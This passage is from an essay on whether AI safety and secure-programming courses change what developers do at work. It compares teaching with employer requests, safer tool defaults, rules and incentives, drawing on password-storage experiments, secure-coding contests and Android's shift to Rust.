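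OpenAI has said that it wants to develop AI that can improve itself. A commenter on Rinberg's account considered this extremely dangerous and objected that a course close to the company might dismiss such concerns and focus on short-term harms. Barak did schedule a whole lecture on recursive self-improvement. Another commenter replied that the connection to OpenAI is acceptable if the instructor makes clear that many reasonable people consider the companies irresponsible. This commenter was more worried that people with stronger concerns about AI rarely get to teach such courses.

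Companies can also influence students through software. Thinking Machines gave the San Diego class access to Tinker, its service for training models. According to the course website, sponsorship doesn't affect grading or content, but students will still leave knowing how to use Tinker, so the sponsor has helped choose their default tool. This may be good for safety, since the company's DPO guide includes an evaluation step.

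### Who takes an elective

The insurance graduate would probably not have taken any of these courses. One of the Harvard students who introduce themselves in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* already helped run the university's AI safety group. Brown's student group describes its programme as a first step towards a career in safety research, and the MIT curriculum ends with a week on research and careers. These aims are sensible, but someone who plans to build chatbots for insurers could reasonably conclude that the courses are meant for other people.

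Security electives had the same limitation, since nearly all the leading programmes let students graduate without one.

Safety courses can also attract students with little prior interest in safety. The Christchurch course drew people who liked AI but hadn't thought much about safety. In Harvard's evaluation, where students could give more than one reason for enrolling, 14 ticked a departmental requirement and 22 ticked "elective". The course was presumably one of several that counted towards their degrees. Students who need to fill a gap in their timetable may take a safety course even if they would never join a reading group.

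Enrollment in AI safety courses depends on staff capacity as well as student interest. At Harvard, 274 people filled in the interest form for an AI safety class and 65 ended up in it. Some of the others may have lost interest, but the staff could hardly have supervised four times as many projects.

Making such a course compulsory might not work well. Rinberg doubts the course would have succeeded with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn, didn't care much about grades and could cope with vague instructions. A required course would need clearer assignments and much less individual supervision. The Japanese course is easier to copy because it needs no computing budget, and one planted-fault exercise would fit into an ordinary machine learning course without adding a new requirement.

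### The case for training specialists

A course can affect what practitioners do without reaching all of them. A safer default can reach developers whatever they have studied, as Android's did. If one graduate of a safety course went to work on TRL and added a refusal test, the web developer would run it without hearing of the course. One person who knows a technique may also teach it to a whole department, as happened among the physicists Kaiser studied. If techniques spread in these ways, training 65 students well each year could matter more than giving thousands one compulsory lecture.

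The available data show that these courses can influence careers, but don't cover what graduates do in their jobs. Of the 32 Harvard students who answered a question about their plans for study or work, 18 said the course had affected them "quite a bit" or "very much so", and one said not at all. If everyone who didn't answer was unaffected, those 18 make up 28% of the class. BlueDot reported in 2024 that 37% of the people on its 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety, up from 5% when they began. Some of this large increase may have had other causes, since people who apply for an alignment course often want such a job already, and the number of jobs was growing.

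Harvard's admissions could provide a fairer comparison. Staff chose students partly by their Homework Zero scores, so some applicants who just missed a place were probably very similar to some who just got in. In a few years, a researcher could ask both groups where they work and which tests they run on models. The groups would be small, and staff also considered interest and background, so only a large difference would be convincing.

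Safety courses can also reinforce what students learn in ordinary courses. A Harvard student concluded from one such course that alignment is closely tied to capabilities, and that its methods "can be used to make better (as well as safer) models". The student is right, but ordinary courses already teach this view of RLHF.

How much specialists affect ordinary practice depends heavily on the jobs they take. Someone who joins a frontier laboratory to study the inside of its models may do valuable work without affecting how an insurer tests a chatbot. Someone who maintains a training library, writes a popular tutorial or sets the instructions for a coding assistant could affect that testing within a week. The MIT group's careers session covers research, and mentioning these other jobs too might do as much for ordinary practice.

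## Whether teaching changes what people do at work

Few students will ever maintain a training library or write a popular tutorial, so for most of them a lecture on red-teaming affects practice only if they later attack their own models. The lecturer has to teach the technique, and the student has to be able to carry it out on a real system and still do it years later without being asked. Surveys of syllabi and textbooks cover only the teaching. Security researchers have tested the ability and the habit, mostly with students and small invented tasks, and teaching does not reliably produce either.

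### What people can do after a course

In *Identifying Gaps in the Secure Programming Knowledge and Skills of Students* (2022), Lam, Fang and colleagues watched 21 students at two American universities work through five short problems in C. All had taken a computer systems course, the kind whose code and textbooks Almansoori and colleagues audited. The students could search the web, read documentation and test their code. The consent form mentioned security, but the interviewers did not say during the session that they were looking for it.

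*Towards Finding the Missing Pieces to Teach Secure Programming Skills to Students* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, reports that 17 students used at least one unsafe function and 14 wrote insecure code. Eleven suggested a fix for buffer overflow that would not work, usually a bigger buffer. One proposed finding the longest name in the world and making the buffer slightly bigger than that, but an attacker could still enter a longer input. Another student said "I think it works" and kept gets in the answer, even though the compiler had warned that it was dangerous and the test run had ended with the message "stack smashing detected".

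The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show how much the systems course helped. Many such courses barely mention unsafe functions, so some of these students may never have been taught about them. The few who understood the subject well had generally taken a security course.

The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests tested people whose training researchers could check. Teams had just under two weeks to write a program to a specification, such as a secure log or the link between a bank and a cash machine, and then attacked one another's programs for points. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months examining 94 of these programs and found 182 different vulnerabilities. About three-quarters of the teams had entered to complete an online course series that included software security and cryptography. *Build It, Break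 It, Fix It Contests*, a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the length of the series as 24 weeks. Participants averaged 8.9 years of software development experience.

The lecture slides had covered every protection that the contests called for. Only 5% of the course teams left out the obvious protections, but 55% left out less obvious ones. The secure log, for example, needed encryption so that an intruder couldn't read the file, which nearly everyone would think of. It also needed a way to detect changes, because an intruder may be able to change an encrypted file without reading it. Votipka and colleagues suspect that the course may not have gotten such points across.

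The study found no significant difference between teams from the course and other teams, or between more and less experienced developers, and concluded that any effect was probably small. The comparison is weak because the other teams had chosen to enter a security contest, so many of them may also have had training. The teaching might even explain the low rate of obvious omissions. If AI courses work in the same way, a graduate might remember to test a model with a few rude or dangerous requests but not think to check whether her fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

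Practice with an expert produces better results. Bishop and Orvis (2006), in *A Clinic to Teach Good Programming Practices*, borrowed the idea of the writing clinic, which English departments and law schools use to help students with work for other courses. Bishop (2008) tried a programming clinic in a computer security class at the University of California, Davis. Students had to take their program to the clinic before handing it in, and an expert went through its faults with them.

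| Problem in the program | Before the clinic | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls such as strcpy | 53% | 12% |
| Password left in memory after use | 70% | 0% |
| A file could be swapped between the check and the change | 100% | 12% |
| No check that the file's date made sense | 82% | 35% |

The class emphasised secure programming, so the 53% is as interesting as the 12%. Four students also forgot the zero byte at the end of a text, the strncpy mistake described earlier. Seven of the 24 students never did the program, and Bishop thought refusing to grade anyone who skipped the clinic was probably too harsh.

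In a later trial with voluntary visits, *Effect of the Secure Programming Clinic on Learners' Secure Programming Practices*, Dark, Stuart and colleagues (2016) scored the programs of 42 students from a class of 104 on 16 secure habits. The 36 who visited the clinic finished with an average of 70%, compared with 38% for the six who didn't. Keener students presumably visited more, which would exaggerate the clinic's effect. This is less of a worry because students who first visited after getting their marks back had scored 21% on their first attempt, almost the same as the 19% scored by those who never visited, and then rose to 70%. But the comparison group had only six people, and students could win back up to 80% of the marks they had lost for insecure code.

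These trials show that an expert can get students to repair a program before they hand it in, but nobody checked the students' next programs. In *A Clinic for "Secure" Programming* (2010), Bishop complains that students learn robust programming habits in courses that give marks for them, then often drop them in advanced courses. On a mailing list for secure programmers, Bishop wrote that the clinic seemed to work at both introductory and advanced levels "provided the students used it".

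### What people do when nobody asks

The best evidence on what people do unprompted comes from experiments on storing passwords. Before storing a password, a website should add random text, called a salt, and run the result through a slow function that nobody can reverse. The site can then check a password at login, but a thief who copies the database can't read the passwords directly.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) paid 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn to write the sign-up page for a social network in a working day. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely, and told the rest only that the study was about the usability of programming tools. The researchers then doubled the group to 40 in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018).

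Some of the students said afterwards that they would have taken more care for a real company. So the researchers posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance programmers for much the same job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019). The table leaves out one freelancer who guessed that the job was a study.

| Participants | Stored passwords securely when told to | When not told |
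|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers, first version | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The standard for "securely" in the table was generous, since it included freelancers who used MD5, an old function so fast to compute that attackers can try enormous numbers of guesses.

Because the researchers assigned the freelancers at random, the two groups should have been about equally able. If 62% can do the job when told and 19% do it unprompted, then roughly

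```
0.19 / 0.62  ≈  0.31
```

or 31% of the able ones do it without a request. This assumes that anyone who did it unprompted would also have done it on request. A course that made every freelancer able, but left that habit alone, would raise the unprompted rate from 19% to about 31%. A client who simply asked would get 62%. The groups are too small to take these figures literally, and among the students the habit was so rare that better ability alone would have achieved nothing.

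Several people had the knowledge and did not use it. One of the first 20 students rated his knowledge of secure password storage at seven out of seven but stored the passwords as plain text. Another rated his at two, but the researchers had told him to store the passwords securely, and his solution was among the best. In an early trial, a few students finished the task, saw a questionnaire about password security, and went back to add the protection to their code. In the C interviews, two students who had taken a security course first used `gets` and corrected themselves only when a later question, or remembering the survey's topic, made them think of overflows.

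The freelancers' explanations were mostly about who was responsible for security, and most of those who discussed this said the client should include it in the task description. When the researchers asked 18 of them to fix passwords stored as plain text, one asked for €20 more. Twelve of the 18 then used a method that counted as secure, and four of those 12 scored six out of seven for quality. Half of the 18 needed no more than about three hours. One called the fix "a piece of cake" and spent ten minutes adding MD5, which is too weak for storing passwords.

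At least half of the 40 students had taken a security course, and Naiakshina and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on whether the solution was secure. But their estimate was so uncertain that courses could have cut the odds of a secure solution by about 70% or multiplied them by seven. They say that an earlier study by Yasemin Acar and colleagues found that courses helped, but elsewhere in the paper they describe that study as finding no link with security background. The experiments are much more informative about requests than about courses, because the researchers assigned the request at random, while the students had chosen their own courses.

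### What evaluations of AI teaching have measured

No published study seems to link an AI syllabus to what its students later do at work. The closest research concerns ethics modules, and it measures opinions and attitudes.

*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a Harvard pilot in which philosophers taught one or two sessions in each of 14 ordinary computer science courses. In the machine learning course, students discussed theories of discrimination, then had to design a fair hiring algorithm and defend their choices. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed found the sessions interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later courses.

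These are good results for a new programme, but they show only that the students liked it. Grosz and colleagues started it because, while teaching two earlier electives, they noticed that even students who cared about ethics quickly lost sight of it once they were working on a technical design. Something very similar happened with the passwords. Repeating the modules across many courses, which they hoped would make ethical thinking a habit, is a sensible response, but student surveys can't show whether it worked.

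Northeastern University has run similar modules since 2019 in computer science, data science and cybersecurity courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) tested whether they changed attitudes that the university's team considers central to building technology ethically. Attitudes are closer to conduct than enjoyment is, but they are still a poor substitute for it. Of the students who were told to store the passwords securely, 14 believed they had, and nine of those said they would have done so without being told. Of the 20 students who were not told, only two tried.

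The password experiment would be easy to adapt to AI. A researcher could hire 40 people to fine-tune a customer service model, tell half of them that it must stay safe, and count how many in each half test its refusals. If the researcher hired enough people and recorded which courses each had taken, the results would also show whether any course affected how often people test refusals when nobody has mentioned safety to them.

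### What AI practitioners report

Surveys of people who build AI products give some idea of which safety steps they take. They provide less information about why, and almost none about where people learned those steps.

LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring AI agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About 89% said they had some way of recording what their agents did, while 52% ran tests on a fixed set of examples. The sample probably leans towards people who already use such tools. Recording an agent's steps also helps find ordinary bugs, so some of the 89% may not be watching for dangerous behaviour. These tools can record automatically, whereas a person has to write a test set, so the gap between the two figures is what one would expect if convenience mattered a lot.

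For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 detailed case studies. They reported that 70% prompted ready-made models instead of training them, and that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Someone who never trains a model has no reason to use DPO, even if she learned it at university. Human evaluation is often a form of oversight, but the person checking may be looking only for wrong answers.

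Published documents are less encouraging. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which an academic team released in early 2026, covers 30 prominent agents, and the developers of 25 of them had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Some had presumably run tests without disclosing them. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern among smaller developers. In about 32,000 model descriptions on Hugging Face, developers had filled in the section on training far more often than the sections on limitations and evaluation.

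In a 2024 survey of nearly 400 software professionals by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, 69% named experience on the job as a main way of learning secure development. If AI practitioners are similar, a graduate's first employer could matter at least as much as her degree. In the same survey, 58% said a lack of time made secure development hard, and 50% cited a lack of awareness and training. The order of those two answers means little, because people may find it easier to blame the schedule than their own knowledge.

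### Employers, deadlines, ready-made models and rules

The password experiments support the employer's request as an explanation more strongly than any other, because the researchers changed only the request. This explanation also fits the graduate at the insurance company, who would have attacked the model if her manager had asked. But how useful a request is depends on what the person making it knows. The fictional start-up asked for secure storage and accepted anything that looked scrambled, as a client with little knowledge of security might. Three of the 18 freelancers who got the second request responded with Base64, a standard way of rewriting text that anyone can easily reverse.

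The effects of money and time are harder to separate from the effect of asking for security. Half of the freelancers paid €200 delivered a secure first version, compared with six of the 20 paid €100, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the description mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200, a statistically significant difference. So some programmers do treat security as extra work and expect more money for it. An AI safety test also takes time, so a manager who wants a chatbot on the website by Friday has implicitly decided against testing it.

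The use of ready-made models may explain much of what looks like neglect. The company that made the model has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests and tested the result, so a developer who only writes prompts can reasonably rely on some of that work. The graduate can rely on it less, because fine-tuning can undo it. The company also didn't know that her chatbot would handle insurance claims, so it didn't test whether the chatbot would reveal a neighbour's records. This explanation best fits practitioners who don't modify the model, and they appear to be the majority.

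Rules can make people take a step they never learned, if the rules apply to them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI generally treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Training on two thousand conversations would use far less, so the graduate's company would avoid those duties, though others might apply. New York City more directly requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, but the low count does show that a rule may change little when employers have that discretion.

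Some older evidence suggests that incentives affect how websites handle passwords. Joseph Bonneau and Sören Preibusch examined 150 websites in 2010. Naiakshina and colleagues report that, in that study, sites that stored payment details handled passwords properly, while the worst practices were on content sites, which had little incentive to protect passwords. The programmers at both kinds of site had presumably gone to similar universities. Card companies impose security rules on merchants, and a shop loses more from a break-in than a newspaper does, so rules and self-interest probably both contributed to the difference.

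Tools are another possible explanation for what people do at work, but the password experiments show that having a good tool isn't enough. Half of the students used Spring, a Java framework with ready-made functions for storing passwords, and half used JavaServer Faces, where they had to write the code themselves. All seven secure solutions in Spring scored six out of seven, while the five in JavaServer Faces scored between two and six. But none of the ten Spring students who hadn't been told about security used the functions. Spring improved the work of students who already meant to store passwords securely. To help the others, it would have had to protect passwords by default, and Naiakshina and colleagues couldn't find a framework that did.

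All 12 students with a secure solution had copied code from the web, and most had found pages with good, current examples. This complicates the usual warning against copying, and it gives tutorial writers a lot of influence over people who have decided to make their code secure but don't know how.

### Who deserves the credit in security

Security practitioners have had decades to try both teaching and better tools, so the field's record should help separate the effects of the two. Memory errors are the clearer case.

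In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. For most of that time, the company had required its software teams to take security training every year and had banned strcpy and similar functions from new code. The steady share doesn't prove that the training failed, since training might have reduced every kind of vulnerability equally, but it is disappointing given how much effort Microsoft put into the training and the ban.

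Around 2019 Google's Android team instead began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. In 2025 the company estimated that its Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++. A change in university teaching can't explain a fall that fast. Leading American programmes still rarely required a security course in 2019, and most of the programmers working on Android in 2024 must have graduated before any later reform could reach them.

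The contest results support the same conclusion. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), a statistical study of three contests from 2015 and 2016, found that programs in type-safe compiled languages were about 11 times less likely to contain a security flaw than programs in C or C++. Teams picked their own languages, and the more careful ones may have avoided C. Even so, the difference is much larger than the effect of training, which researchers could not detect in the later analysis.

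Compilers also helped, though less visibly. The "stack smashing detected" message that puzzled the students in the C interviews comes from a protection that many compilers add automatically. This protection places a secret value next to the buffer and stops the program if that value changes. The student who kept `gets` in their program had learned nothing from the message, but an attacker who tried the classic overflow would probably have crashed the program instead of taking it over.

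It is less clear that SQL injection has declined. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the risks to web applications, moved injection of all kinds from first place in 2017 to third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. MITRE, which keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, ranked SQL injection second on its 2025 list. The two lists use different data, and a rank can fall because something else got worse. But programmers still make this mistake. In 2023, 25 years after programmers first described SQL injection in public, attackers used it against MOVEit, a commercial program for transferring files, and stole data from thousands of organisations.

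Where SQL injection has become rare, much of the reason is that web frameworks prevent it by default. Popular frameworks such as Django and Ruby on Rails normally use parameterized queries automatically, so a developer can avoid injection without having heard of it. Matthew Finifter and David Wagner compared nine versions of the same web application, written by different professional teams. As Naiakshina and colleagues summarise the results, the choice of programming language made no difference to security, but protections that a framework applied automatically did prevent vulnerabilities. The exception was password storage, where developers had to switch the protection on and didn't. Textbooks probably didn't drive the improvement, since some database textbooks were still teaching code vulnerable to injection in 2019.

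Nobody has directly measured how much education helped reduce programming mistakes such as overflows, and doing so would be difficult. Security engineers had to learn about overflows somewhere before they built defences against them. But most of the evidence suggests it was mainly languages, compilers and frameworks that stopped ordinary programmers from making these mistakes.

### The case for teaching, and the case for changing the defaults

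The best argument for teaching is that the people who build safety tools need to understand the problems those tools prevent. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes a database library that accepts a query only if its text comes from a trusted source, such as a constant in the program's code. A programmer who tries to insert user input into that text gets an error before the program can run. Thousands of programmers can use the library safely without understanding SQL injection, but its designers had to understand it very well. Similarly, anyone who adds a refusal test to TRL first has to know why fine-tuned models need one.

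This argument is sound, but it mainly supports training the few people who maintain widely used tools, and many of them may have learned what they know at work. However, nobody can tell which students will later maintain a popular library. A short introduction for everyone might be worthwhile if it leads even a few future maintainers to take a specialist course.

The opposing argument is that if a default can protect people who know nothing, the effort should go into defaults. In the contests, two teams used a standard library for encrypted connections but did not turn on the required check of the other side's identity. The check was off by default, and Votipka and colleagues say that the documentation did not mention this. Having the check on by default would have protected both teams, whereas 24 weeks of lectures had not reliably prevented such mistakes.

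But people can switch a default off. Another team in the same contests used a database library that automatically protected against tampering, and disabled that protection to make its program faster. Its members may have believed a second check remained in place. Someone who doesn't know what a safety test is for will be just as tempted to remove it when it delays a launch.

AI also has no equivalent of Rust yet. A compiler can reject a whole class of memory errors because everyone agrees on what a memory error is, but whether an answer is harmful depends on who is asking and what the product is for. Even if TRL had a built-in refusal test, an insurer would still have to decide whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable, and realise that the test should include a customer pretending to be his neighbour. Votipka and colleagues similarly concluded that automatic code checkers could have caught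 some of the vulnerabilities in the contests, but that most came from teams that had misunderstood what their program needed to do.

The freelancers' results suggest teaching the people who commission the work, as well as tool makers and model builders. Most of the freelancers who stored passwords as plain text could do better within a day once the client asked. A manager at the insurance company doesn't need to know how DPO works to ask who has tried to break the chatbot, what they found, and what result would have stopped the launch. Business courses could teach those questions in an afternoon. Asking won't be enough by itself, since about four in ten of the students and freelancers who were asked for secure storage from the start still failed to deliver it in their first version.
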